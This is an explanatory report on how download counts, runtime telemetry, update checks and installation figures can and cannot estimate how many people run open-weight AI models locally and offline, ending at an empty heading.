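# Estimating How Many People Run Open-Weight AI Models Locally and Offline

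## What local use leaves on record

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download and run. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Some people use these models through a company that runs them on its own servers, which is called hosted inference. Others run them on hardware they control and send no request to a model provider, which is called local inference. Once the files are on the machine, local inference can work without a network connection, for example on a laptop in a plane or in an office that keeps its computers off the internet. This offline use creates no record outside the machine.

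Published figures on open-weight models measure different things. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models up to March 2026. In July, Ollama (2026), a company whose program of the same name runs models on personal computers, announced 8.9 million monthly active developers. Neither figure measures how many people run models on their own machines, because downloads are not a count of people and some of Ollama's developers use the company's cloud servers. The conclusions such figures can support depend on who records what as a model passes from its publisher to its user.

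### One model's path to a laptop

Suppose a translator wants to run a model on her laptop to help with confidential contracts. She needs the model and a runtime, the program that loads and runs it. Runtimes include Ollama, LM Studio, llama.cpp and vLLM. She picks LM Studio, a desktop app, and downloads the installer from the company's website. The website's server can log that download.

She then searches for a model inside the app. According to the app's privacy policy (LM Studio, 2026), the company receives anonymised search queries, which it does not link to a person, and uses them to measure how often people look for and download each model.

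The files come from Hugging Face, the main hub for downloading models. She probably does not fetch the developer's original, which may be too large for her laptop. Intermediaries publish repackaged copies, usually compressed, in formats such as GGUF that suit ordinary hardware. Each copy has its own page and download count, so a developer who looks only at the original's count misses many downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's own download logs and found that one intermediary account, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

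When the laptop requests the file, Hugging Face's servers also receive its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the company counts everything one address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. Others see much less. The account that published the copy can pay for a dashboard that shows download totals for each of its models, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, while the original developer receives no information about the translator. If she belongs to an organisation with a paid account, its administrator can see how many bytes she downloaded and when she last did so, but not which models she downloaded.

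Prompts typed into a locally run model do not go to an outside server. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists chatting, working with documents and running a local server among the functions that need no connection. Ollama states that it does not see the prompts of people who run models locally. Some runtimes send usage data, or telemetry, to the software's maker, but it contains no conversations. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* describes a default report on the hardware and the model's architecture, which the operator can switch off. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to collect the app version and "request counts", which may or may not include local requests.

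Some software also contacts the hub again long after the download. When a program uses Hugging Face's code library to load a model already on the disk, the library checks the hub for a newer version unless the user has set the offline option described in Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, requests that only check a file can also count as downloads. A laptop that loads the same model every morning can therefore keep adding to the model's download count without downloading anything new.

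The update check is the most regular trace the translator leaves. When she opens LM Studio on a Mac or a Windows machine, the app sends its version, the operating system and her IP address. A software maker can use these checks to estimate the number of active devices. Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, documents one method, which counts only the first check from each device over a set number of recent days. Ollama's desktop app also checks for updates, and its 2024 code set the interval to one hour.

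These checks miss some machines. On Linux, which runs most servers, Ollama's users update by running the installation script again, and LM Studio's updater is unfinished. Ollama has also offered a Mac version without an updater for people who want to manage upgrades themselves. Machines without an internet connection cannot check for updates.

Finally, the translator wants the model on a second computer. The model is a file, so she copies it over on a USB stick, which does not change the hub's count. LM Studio accepts models obtained outside the app, which its documentation calls sideloading. If she brings the installer on the same stick and the second computer stays offline, only she knows that this installation exists.

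### What a hosted provider can record

If the translator had used a hosted model, every request would have reached the provider's servers. The provider could have counted her requests and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the usual unit of billing) by model and by day. In many cases it could also have kept what she wrote. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers that automatically flag content, and OpenAI generally keeps them for up to 30 days.

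OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the company does not retain eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing them. It is therefore safer to say that a hosted provider logs every request than that it keeps the content. Even under zero retention, the text passes through OpenAI's machines, where the company's safety systems evaluate each interaction. With local inference, the developer has no such opportunity to check what is sent or generated.

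The same app can offer both local and cloud inference. LM Studio sells access to cloud models, and Ollama advertises that users whose computers are too weak for a model can run it on Ollama's servers without changing their configuration. Someone who opens a runtime every day may do little or no local inference, and Ollama did not say how many of the 8.9 million developers in its announcement fit this description.

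### Downloads, installations, machines, users and tokens

Reports on local AI often confuse different quantities, so this section defines each one. A download is a file request that a hub counts, and a request counted by a runtime's own catalogue is usually called a pull. An installation is a single setup of a runtime on a machine, and the same machine can have several over time. The installed base is the number of machines that have a working runtime and at least one model at a given time. An active user is a person or machine that uses a runtime within a stated period, usually a month. Tokens generated measure the volume of work, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. Offline use is part of local use, but counts of downloads or users don't show how large a part.

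An invented example shows how much download counts can differ from actual use. An office downloads a model once, stores it on an internal server and copies it to 500 computers that have no internet access. Over a month, 300 employees each use it on 20 working days and generate 2,000 tokens a day. In the same month, a software project uses a different, very small model to test its code 25 times a day for 20 days. Each test starts a temporary machine, installs a runtime, downloads the model, generates ten tokens and erases everything.

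| Over one month | Office | Test system |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the hub | 1 | 500 |
| Installations of a runtime | 500 | 500 |
| Installed base at the end of the month | 500 | 0 |
| People using the model | 300 | 0 |
| Tokens generated | 12,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Inference on machines without internet access | All | None |

The hub's total is 501 downloads. Treating that as a count of machines would give almost exactly the true installed base of 500, but only by luck. It would also give a badly wrong picture of which model people use, because the test system's model would look 500 times as popular as the office's. Counting installations would not help much either, because it gives 1,000, half of which no longer exist.

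Both halves of the example happen in practice. Lambert and Brand note that a large deployment can count as a single download if its operator keeps a local copy. They also note that automated traffic (downloads by test systems, bots and servers without a person choosing to use the model) inflates download totals, especially for small models. Longpre and colleagues point to OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for its own sake but that vLLM's automatic tests download.

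Writers also confuse these quantities in print. In July, Ollama announced "almost one million new installs per week" and said separately that usage had doubled since January to 8.9 million developers. Tunguz, whose firm led the investment that Ollama was announcing, wrote that the number of developers was growing by nearly one million every week. But doubling to 8.9 million in roughly half a year means gaining about 4.5 million developers, or fewer than 200,000 a week on average. Growth may have sped up by July, but it seems likelier that many installations were reinstallations, second computers, temporary machines, or people who tried the program once and left.

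### Proxies, questions and rival views

Nobody can count offline machines directly, so every estimate relies on proxies. Hub downloads show how often machines request a model's files. Runtime makers use installer downloads, update checks and pulls to count how many copies of their program are in contact with them. Surveys record whether people say they run models themselves, and can include people whose computers never go online. Forum activity shows what enthusiasts run and talk about. Hardware figures give an upper limit on the number of machines with enough memory to run a given model. Internet scans find exposed servers, which are runtimes that anyone on the internet can reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 of them over 293 days.

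People want to learn from these proxies how many people use local models, which models they use, and what they use them for. Downloads mostly help show which models people choose, while runtime counts and surveys help estimate the number of users. Purpose is the hardest to establish because the best evidence of it is in prompts that stay on the user's machine. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports on safety-stripped models, which are open-weight models whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed. Its evidence of what people do with them is anecdotal: posts on X, a message in a pro-ISIS chat room, and a recommendation on a cybercrime forum.

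Opinions differ on how much the missing records matter. Longpre and colleagues hold that hub downloads, once filtered for automated traffic, are "by far the most reliable metric" of adoption, and Lambert and Brand find that the other usage data they have show the same trends. On a stricter view, only counts of installations and people are acceptable, because filtering downloads cannot show how many people use a file or whether an office has copied it to 499 other computers. Some security researchers see the missing records as a safety problem, and SentinelLABS stresses that the servers it found operate outside the monitoring that hosted platforms provide by default. Defenders of local use see the lack of records as a protection worth keeping, and Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) presents it as a reason to run a model locally.

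## The case for filtered download records

Hugging Face's logs go back to June 2020 and cover every public model on the site. No survey covers as much, and runtime makers can't see who uses rival programs. Researchers who rely on download records accept that many of the logged requests are unrelated to a person using a model, but they argue that they understand the causes of this noise well enough to remove most of it. Their success depends first on how Hugging Face counts downloads.

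### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face adds one to a model's download count whenever its servers receive a request for one of the model's query files, which are files chosen to stand for the whole model. A large model's parameters may fill dozens of files, so counting every file would record dozens of downloads each time someone fetched the model. The counting happens entirely on the servers, and the user's machine sends no extra information.

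The usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure and that many programs read before they load the parameters. The makers of a software library can register a different rule, so the counts for two similar models may measure slightly different things. According to a forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, the hub records nothing when people fetch only the parameters and not the query file.

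Hugging Face has a separate counting rule for GGUF, the format of many repackaged copies. It counts a request for any GGUF file as a download, because the file contains everything a runtime needs and users don't have to fetch config.json. Publishers often offer the same model in several GGUF files, each compressed to a different degree. Someone who copies a folder of twelve versions therefore adds twelve downloads, instead of one like the translator from the earlier example, who picks a single version. According to Hugging Face's documentation, most people download a single file, so this overcount is probably small.

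The type of request matters more, because the hub counts both GET requests, which ask for the file itself, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as whether the file has changed. This is why the update checks described earlier can inflate a model's total. Hugging Face applies its five-minute merging to datasets but not to models, and it warns that the totals it gives publishers are also "not deduplicated by user". Some publishers can buy logs of individual requests, with each user's ID or address scrambled, but only for their own models, so everyone else has to work with the public count.

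The public count can also go down, which a total of past downloads should never do. In June 2026, a developer who records the hub's all-time totals every day reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the figure for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's had fallen by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but gave no cause. The counting rule does not seem to have changed, since the same thread describes it as the documentation does.

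In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Hugging Face staff member yjernite lists several other sources of error, including temporary machines whose addresses keep changing, VPNs, and spam that the company may remove long afterward. The post, on the company's pages for researchers, recommends treating the count as a noisy variable, meaning a measurement whose error a study has to allow for. Hugging Face adds that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. This advice applies to estimates of how many people run models locally, because that number is an absolute figure.

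### Automated traffic in the raw counts

Hugging Face had recorded 45.4 billion downloads by 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). That is more than five for every person alive. Among the 50 most-downloaded publishers, models with fewer than one billion parameters made up 92% of downloads where the model's size was known. Most of these small models sort, label or index text, images and sound, and cannot hold a conversation. Many are also old. BERT, a family of text models Google introduced in 2018, accounted for 64% of Google's downloads.

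Some download counts are too high to come from people clicking on links. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year figures, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that software uses to search text, received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Only 5,156 users had liked it. In *Report*, on an audio model's page, the user llama-anon asked whether a count of 758 million downloads in one month was a mistake.

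Some automated traffic reflects real use. A shop's website may download all-MiniLM-L6-v2 every time it starts a new server, and thousands of customers may search the catalogue with it. But the number of server starts is a poor measure of the number of customers, and it doesn't measure how many people run models on their own computers. Other automated traffic, such as vLLM's test downloads of OPT-125M, reflects no real use.

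Coding agents, which write and run software on a person's behalf, make it harder to decide which downloads to filter out. Hugging Face says they have made tens of millions of requests to the hub. The requests carry the agent's name, so the company could remove them from its counts, but it is less clear whether it should. An agent may fetch a model that its user wants to run, or it may try five models and delete them all.

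### Removing the noise

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and could clean them in ways outsiders cannot. Four of the nine authors worked for Hugging Face, which explains the access but is also a reason to look closely at their view that downloads are the best measure of adoption. After filtering, their data contain 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads through August 2025.

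Longpre and colleagues began by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. This removes repeat downloads, such as those from a program that crashes and restarts 50 times in an afternoon. In the invented example, it could reduce the test system's 500 downloads to 20, one for each working day, but only if the hub counts the temporary machines as one user. The paper does not explain how the hub identifies users. In the logs it sells to publishers, Hugging Face uses the account if someone is logged in and the IP address if not. By that method, 25 temporary machines with 25 addresses would count as 25 users, and an office of 300 people behind one address would count as one.

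The daily limit probably explains most of the twentyfold gap between the raw total of 45.4 billion downloads and the filtered total of 2.2 billion. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports 1.7 billion "unique" downloads for all of the hub's two million or more models, which is fewer than the 2.2 billion it reports for only some of them. The paper does not reconcile the two figures.

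Longpre and colleagues also dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. Most of these are used only by the person who uploaded them, and they would distort any statistic about the typical model. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of downloads. These counts are also hard to reconcile with The AI Wire's report that 85.6% of the 2.96 million models on the hub in 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models with 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier with a stricter way of counting.

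Neither step filters out OPT-125M. The model has far more than 200 downloads, and vLLM's tests run day after day, so a limit of one per day still leaves many downloads. Longpre and colleagues added what they call a rolling window filter, which counts a download only within a year of the model's creation. Meta released OPT-125M in May 2022, so its downloads stop counting from about May 2023. The reasoning is that people tend to move on to better models within a year, while old software keeps requesting the same files until someone changes the code.

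This filter removes people who are happy with a two-year-old model. It also removes the shop's search engine, although its customers are real. Tests that use new models stay in the data. Lambert and Brand point out that a small model with an unusual design may attract extra test traffic, because developers use it to stand in for every other model of that design.

The one-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, and in a revised version of the paper Longpre and colleagues repeat the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Both analyses show the same main pattern, in which downloads became less concentrated on a few models and developers, then more concentrated again in 2025. Without a limit, however, old models such as BERT visibly dominate. In the revision, Longpre and colleagues are also more modest about what the data mean, describing downloads as a proxy for "relative attention and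 reuse" that does not directly measure deployment.

### What the filtered records suggest about local use

The best evidence of local use in these records comes from accounts that repackage models for ordinary computers. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of recent models' downloads, the largest share of any account. Adding comfy, which serves users of an image-generation program, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, brings the share to over 22%. Someone who downloads a file from one of these accounts probably intends to run it on a personal machine, which isn't true of someone who downloads BERT.

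The ranking depends heavily on the filters, though. In the raw totals that *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* collected in October 2025, lmstudio-community was not in the top 50 on its own. The rankings differ partly because automated traffic goes mainly to older models, and partly because a repackaging account publishes new copies whenever a developer releases a model, so its files are nearly always less than a year old and the rolling window filter rarely excludes them. The 16.4% suggests that repackaged copies are a large part of what people download when a model is new, but it does not measure the local share of all use.

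Among the most-downloaded models, the share of downloads going to compressed versions also rose, from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Compression allows many models to fit into a laptop's memory, but companies also use it to save money on servers.

The mean size of downloaded models can mislead because a few downloads of very large models raise it sharply. In 2025 the mean was about 20 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million. Suppose that 97 of 100 downloads are of a model with 400 million parameters and three are of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The mean is then 20.5 billion, though nobody has downloaded a model close to that size. This is fairly close to what happened, since DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 2.8% of the downloads of recent models.

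Longpre and colleagues conclude that a minority of users with powerful hardware have moved to huge models while most have not. That seems right, but the median doesn't describe the typical local chatbot either, because it includes small models for search and classification, which someone who wants help with a contract wouldn't choose.

### Counting only language models

Lambert and Brand avoid that problem by tracking about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leaving out image generators and models that only search or classify. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads in this group, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. These are more plausible sizes for a model that someone talks to on a home computer.

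Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand past download figures for six major developers, and since July 2025 they have recorded the hub's public totals every day. They cleaned the older figures by looking for abnormal spikes in each model's daily downloads, using the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the daily figures. If the middle half of a model's daily figures runs from 10,000 to 14,000 downloads, the range is 4,000. Lambert and Brand set their limit at 2.5 times the range, which in the usual version of the method would put the cut-off at 24,000. This would flag a day with 300,000 downloads but miss a test system that adds 5,000 every day, because the test system raises the normal level instead of producing a spike.

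From August 2025 they stopped removing spikes and added the unfiltered monthly increases to the cleaned total. They had also begun to collect data on every organisation, not just the large ones. Both changes tend to raise the later figures, so some of the sixfold growth in tracked downloads between March 2025 and March 2026 may come from the method. The hub's counters also dropped in June 2026, so anyone who calculates monthly downloads from the change in an all-time total would have recorded negative downloads for some models.

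The paper gives two download totals for the same models and period. The first, 2.04 billion, is the sum of 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. Lambert and Brand do not explain the second, "over 3 billion", which may be the total before they removed outliers. The 2.04 billion figure is the one to use because the regional comparisons all rest on it.

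The list consists mainly of developers' own releases, which is a more serious limitation for studying local use. The AI Wire reports that the hub holds 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models and that Qwen published 54 of them. A count of Qwen's own pages therefore misses most of the places where people with ordinary computers get a Qwen model.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Small models get more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and because testers prefer them. New models also have had less time to collect downloads. To make fairer comparisons, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

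RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has received t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is a benchmark for models in the same size class, b. To find it, Lambert and Brand take up to 20 of the most popular models in the class, count each one's downloads t days after its release, and use the tenth-highest count. They prefer this to an average because a single hit could raise an average roughly tenfold. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the benchmark.

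Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The benchmark for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads at the same age, only slightly more, but scored 13.1 because few models of its size get that many.

RAM corrects for some automated traffic without identifying it. If automated tests double the downloads of every model in a class, the scores stay the same. RAM cannot correct for traffic that affects one model more than its peers, as may have happened with DeepSeek V3.2. Lambert and Brand describe this model as an underperformer, with 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. Yet it has 16 million downloads in their list of the most-downloaded models, which comes from a snapshot taken before the model was 180 days old. It must have gained more than 15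 million downloads in less than three months. Interest may have surged, but hardly anyone can run a model with 685 billion parameters at home, so automated requests or a change in how downloads are counted seem more likely.

### Do other usage data agree?

Lambert and Brand defend the use of downloads by comparing them with other evidence, which they find "strongly correlated" with downloads and similar in distribution. They do not report a correlation coefficient. Their main comparison is with OpenRouter, a company that routes customers' requests to models hosted by many providers and publishes how many tokens each model handles.

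The two sources do show the same trend by country. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and their share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

The claim of a similar distribution does not hold for individual organisations, although both sources show the same shift from American to Chinese models. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it handled 27.2% of the tokens, but Lambert and Brand themselves write that it had no corresponding footprint in downloads. Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means that no Llama model was among the ten that OpenRouter reported. But Llama's total downloads grew from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. DeepSeek and Xiaomi together handled 58% of tokens in January 2026, leaving at most 42%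 for Qwen and everyone else, yet a month earlier Qwen had received more downloads than eight leading rivals combined.

Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but rejected it because it covers a limited range of models and users, and its figures favour models that are not available through an API elsewhere. Others add that it underrepresents small models, which people can run themselves. These limits make OpenRouter a poor check on downloads, so the mismatch between the two only slightly weakens the case for using downloads. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, has 309 billion parameters. A provider can download it once and serve thousands of customers, so one would expect many tokens and few downloads. More importantly, OpenRouter records only hosted inference, so even a perfect match with downloads would not show that downloads track what people do on their own machines.

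Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, which are models that people make by modifying existing ones. These counts fit the download figures better. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on a Qwen model. But this check is not fully independent, because people publish derivatives on the same hub. Spam also distorted at least one month of the data.

### Trends, shares and numbers of users

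Results can depend heavily on what a researcher counts, as estimates of Chinese models' share of downloads show. Hugging Face (2026) put the share at 41% over the past year, far above the figure in Longpre and colleagues' paper and well below the one implied by Lambert and Brand's totals.

| Source | Downloads counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | Raw, all years to October 2025, top 50 publishers | 5.2% |
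| Longpre and colleagues | Filtered, 2020 to 2025, all types of model | 6.3% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Filtered, models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Past year, as of spring 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |

The figures differ because of several choices about what to count and how. Counts that cover all years give great weight to old American models for search and classification. Longpre and colleagues credit a repackaged copy to the account that published it, so a download of lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model counts as international rather than Chinese. Lambert and Brand look only at language models, where Chinese developers are strongest. None of these choices is wrong, but each figure alone could give a reader a very different idea of China's position.

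The trend in filtered downloads is much more robust than the level. Both research teams find that Chinese models gained ground quickly in 2025, although the teams cleaned the data differently and counted different models. Filtered downloads are good evidence for trends like this one, and for comparisons between models of similar size, type and age.

Filtered download records are poor evidence of how many people use local models. Each filtered download means that what the hub identified as one user requested one model on one day. If a programmer's software checks the hub each time it loads a model, and those checks count, 20 days of work add 20 downloads. Twenty LM Studio users who each fetch a GGUF file once, then use it every day without contacting the hub again, also add 20. Twenty offices that each download a model once and copy it to 500 computers would add 20 as well. Twenty downloads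 could therefore represent one person, 20 people or 10,000 machines, and converting downloads into machines requires assumptions from outside the logs.

Trends also become less reliable if the mix of users changes, and it may be changing now. The AI Wire reports that the number of models on the hub labelled for GGUF grew by 464% in seven months of 2026, while the number labelled for Transformers, Hugging Face's own code library, grew by 16%. If people are moving from software that contacts the hub every day to apps that contact it once, local use could grow considerably while downloads stay flat.

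## The case for counting installations and active users

The main argument for counting installations and active users instead of downloads is that the same number of downloads can come from different numbers of machines. Twenty downloads could come from one programmer whose software keeps contacting the hub, or from twenty LM Studio users who each fetched a file once. The machine count would be one in the first case and twenty in the second. Hosted traffic, the other common measure of a model's popularity, does not help because it leaves out people who run models on their own computers.

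### Small models in hosted traffic

OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz studied the requests that OpenRouter passes to hosted models. They called models with fewer than 15 billion parameters small, those with 15 to 70 billion medium, and the rest large. They found that use of medium models was rising quickly, while the small models' share was falling. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, disputes what that fall means.

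Small models can run on a consumer graphics card or even an ordinary processor, so a small model may look unpopular on OpenRouter because the people who like it run it themselves. This problem affects large models less, since few people own hardware that can run them.

The argument is sound, but Mozilla.ai does not show how much use OpenRouter misses. The article calls it "highly probable" that small models are widely deployed for jobs such as translation, summaries and processing local data, but gives no number of users, machines or tokens. Download records offer some support. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, although automated traffic inflates that share.

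The lack of local use in OpenRouter's data also explains why small models' share is low better than it explains why that share is falling. Suppose OpenRouter handles 100 tokens a year, and small models generate 20 of them in the first year and 10 in the second. Suppose also that people with laptops generate another 50 tokens with small models in the first year. If laptop use stays at 50, small models' share of all tokens falls from 47% to 40%, so it declines overall as well as on OpenRouter. If laptop use triples, their share rises to 64%. Only measuring local use over time could show which scenario is closer to the truth.

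Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest in this gap. The article promotes the company's platform, which can record usage centrally even when the model runs on a laptop, but only for people who choose to use it. The wider Mozilla organisation still uses OpenRouter's data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which charts weekly requests and labels the chart "Routed traffic only". That label is reasonable because the figures cover only hosted inference.

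### Ollama's 8.9 million developers

Ollama's July figures, 8.9 million monthly active developers and almost one million new installs a week, come closest to the kind of count this argument calls for. But Ollama does not explain how it counts in either its press release or the blog post that repeated the 8.9 million figure (Ollama, 2026). It does not define what someone has to do to be active, or say whether a person with two computers counts once or twice.

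"Developers" probably means everyone who uses the program. The press release describes "many" of Ollama's users as professional developers, which implies that others are not.

News outlets reported the same number as three different quantities. Like the press release, The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* gave it as a monthly figure that had doubled since January. BetaKit's *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models* reported nearly nine million customers since the launch in 2023, which is a running total. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) reported that more than 8.9 million developers had used the tool each month since its launch, which cannot be right if the number was half that in January.

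Ollama could count users in several ways from the data it receives, and these would give different answers. Counting accounts would miss people who run local models without signing in. Counting IP addresses would treat an office as one user and could treat a travelling laptop as several. Each installation can have a key pair, a cryptographic credential that identifies it to Ollama's servers. Counting keys would be more precise, but Ollama's documentation mentions keys only for publishing models, fetching private ones and using the cloud, so a machine that does none of these might not be counted.

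Counting update checks would cover more machines, but a check does not show that anyone is using a model. On Mac and Windows, Ollama starts by default when the user logs in. If the company counts update checks, someone who tried a model in February and forgot about it would still count as an active developer in July, as long as the laptop was in use. The total would then be closer to the number of installations than to the number of active users.

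### Installs and the growth in users

Installs can far exceed users. At one million installs a week, Ollama would record 26 million in half a year, or nearly six for each of the roughly 4.5 million monthly developers it gained.

The weekly install rate was probably lower in January, since Ollama was growing, but the company has not published the earlier figures. The table shows how the comparison changes if installs rose steadily over the 26 weeks.

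| Assumed weekly installs | Total over 26 weeks | Installs per additional monthly developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million throughout | 26 million | 5.8 |
| Rising from 500,000 to 1 million | 19.5 million | 4.4 |
| Rising from 100,000 to 1 million | 14.3 million | 3.2 |

The gap could exist because people stopped using Ollama or because some people installed it more than once. In the middle row, if every install came from a new person, about 24 million people would have used Ollama at some point, counting January's users, and 15 million of them would have been inactive by July. If instead nobody stopped using it, the other 15 million installs would have been second computers, reinstallations and temporary machines. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the published figures. The difference matters for estimating the installed base, because people who stop using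 a program often leave it on their computers.

Ollama's definition of a new install could also greatly affect the count. If the company counts requests for the Linux installation script, an upgrade looks the same as a first installation, because Linux users upgrade by running the script again.

### Local and cloud use in one total

Ollama's total does not separate local use from cloud use. According to SiliconANGLE, a developer can switch from a local 7-billion-parameter model to a 400-billion-parameter cloud model by changing one piece of text in a program. The cloud service has a free tier and subscriptions of up to $100 a month.

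Ollama reports that token volume on its cloud service has more than doubled every month on average. A few heavy users could account for most of those tokens, so the growth does not show how many people use the cloud. Still, with cloud use growing this fast, it is risky to treat the doubling in developers since January as a doubling in local use. According to The Next Web, Ollama's chief executive, Jeff Morgan, told reporters that the turning point came around January, when open models became good enough for agentic work such as coding. Many of the models best suited to that work are too large for a laptop.

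Some people run models both locally and in the cloud. Tunguz wrote that he runs models locally for 70–80% of his work and uses Ollama's cloud for complex tasks. He would count as one monthly developer, and a full breakdown would need a category for people who do both.

The total can also understate the number of people. Many developers use Ollama as a component of other software, such as Open WebUI, which provides a chat page that a group can share. An office of 30 people could use one installation this way. The 8.9 million could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people doing local inference. It includes people who use only the cloud, may count some people twice, and leaves out everyone who uses only other runtimes.

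### What the runtimes send back

A better count would need data from all the main runtimes, but they send very different things to their makers.

| Runtime | Data sent to its maker | When | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | App version, IP address and possibly request counts | Hourly update check in the 2024 desktop app | Use a version without the updater, or block the connection |
| LM Studio | App version and build, operating system, IP address | When the app opens | Block the connection or stay offline |
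| llama.cpp | No known usage data | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| vLLM | Hardware, software version, model architecture, temporary ID | At start, then every ten minutes | Change a setting or create a file |

Under its privacy policy, Ollama may also collect device names, general location and "model download metadata", but this does not prove that every copy of the program sends all of it. Ollama has a setting that turns off its cloud features, but the documentation does not describe it as a way to stop update checks.

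LM Studio states that its app contains no telemetry or user-specific tracking. It uses update checks to learn what software and hardware its users have, and it keeps IP addresses only briefly. The company can count checks, but without an identifier it would struggle to tell one person who opens the app ten times from ten people behind the same office connection. An LM Studio check is still better evidence that a person is using the program than one of Ollama's hourly checks, because it happens when someone opens the app.

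llama.cpp is an open-source engine that people can use directly or inside other programs. Ollama builds on it, and LM Studio downloads it as one of its engines, so counts of those two apps include many people who use llama.cpp without knowing it. People who compile the engine themselves and run it from the command line do not appear in either count.

vLLM, which mostly runs on servers, sends the most detailed reports. When it starts, vLLM's code generates a random ID and sends it with a description of the machine, including the number and type of graphics processors and the cloud company, if it detects one. It then sends the same ID every ten minutes to show that it is still running. The program creates a new ID at each start, so a server that restarts every night produces 30 IDs in a 30-day month. One that runs without interruption produces a single ID and about 4,300 reports. The data are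 good for measuring how long vLLM runs and on what hardware, but counting IDs would not give the number of machines.

These reports also do little to separate real use from testing. vLLM's documentation shows an example report, labelled "production", from a machine in Google's cloud that was running a model with the OPT architecture. vLLM's own tests download a small model from the same family, OPT-125M, so the label is only weak evidence that the report came from a real service.

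### Pulls and package installations

Ollama's catalogue also shows how many times people have pulled each model. According to NSHipster, a site for Apple developers, Ollama stores each model as a set of layers, a system it borrowed from Docker, a tool for packaging software. When someone pulls a model, Ollama reads a manifest, a short file that lists the layers, and downloads the ones it does not already have. In NSHipster's example, one layer is about 4 gigabytes.

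A pull therefore has many of the same problems as a hub download. The same person can pull a model several times, on new machines or when the publisher revises it. *Ollama Model Updater*, a tool on GitHub, checks every model on a computer and pulls any that has changed. If ten people each have five models, their first pulls add up to 50. If the publishers revise each model twice in a year, the tool makes another 100 pulls with no new users or models.

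Pull counts help show which models Ollama's users choose. They are less useful for estimating how many people use Ollama, because one person may try dozens of models and another may keep the same one for a year. They also leave out models that people import from a file.

Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs and Linux machines, offers a more direct count. It publishes how many times its users installed each package over the past 30, 90 and 365 days, and distinguishes packages that users requested by name from those installed because other software needed them. Reporting is on by default, but users can turn it off with one command. Homebrew offers both Ollama and llama.cpp, and is one of the few public sources of installation counts for llama.cpp, which is not known to report anything itself.

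Homebrew still counts installations, so installing Ollama on three Macs adds three, and so does installing it three times on one Mac. It has no data on Windows or on people who download the installer from a website. But its figures include some machines that update checks miss. In a 2024 request on GitHub, a user asked Ollama for an option to turn off automatic updates because many Mac users prefer to manage their software through Homebrew. Adding Homebrew's figures to a count based on update checks would not give a reliable total, since nobody knows how many machines appear in both.

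### Counting machines without identifying them

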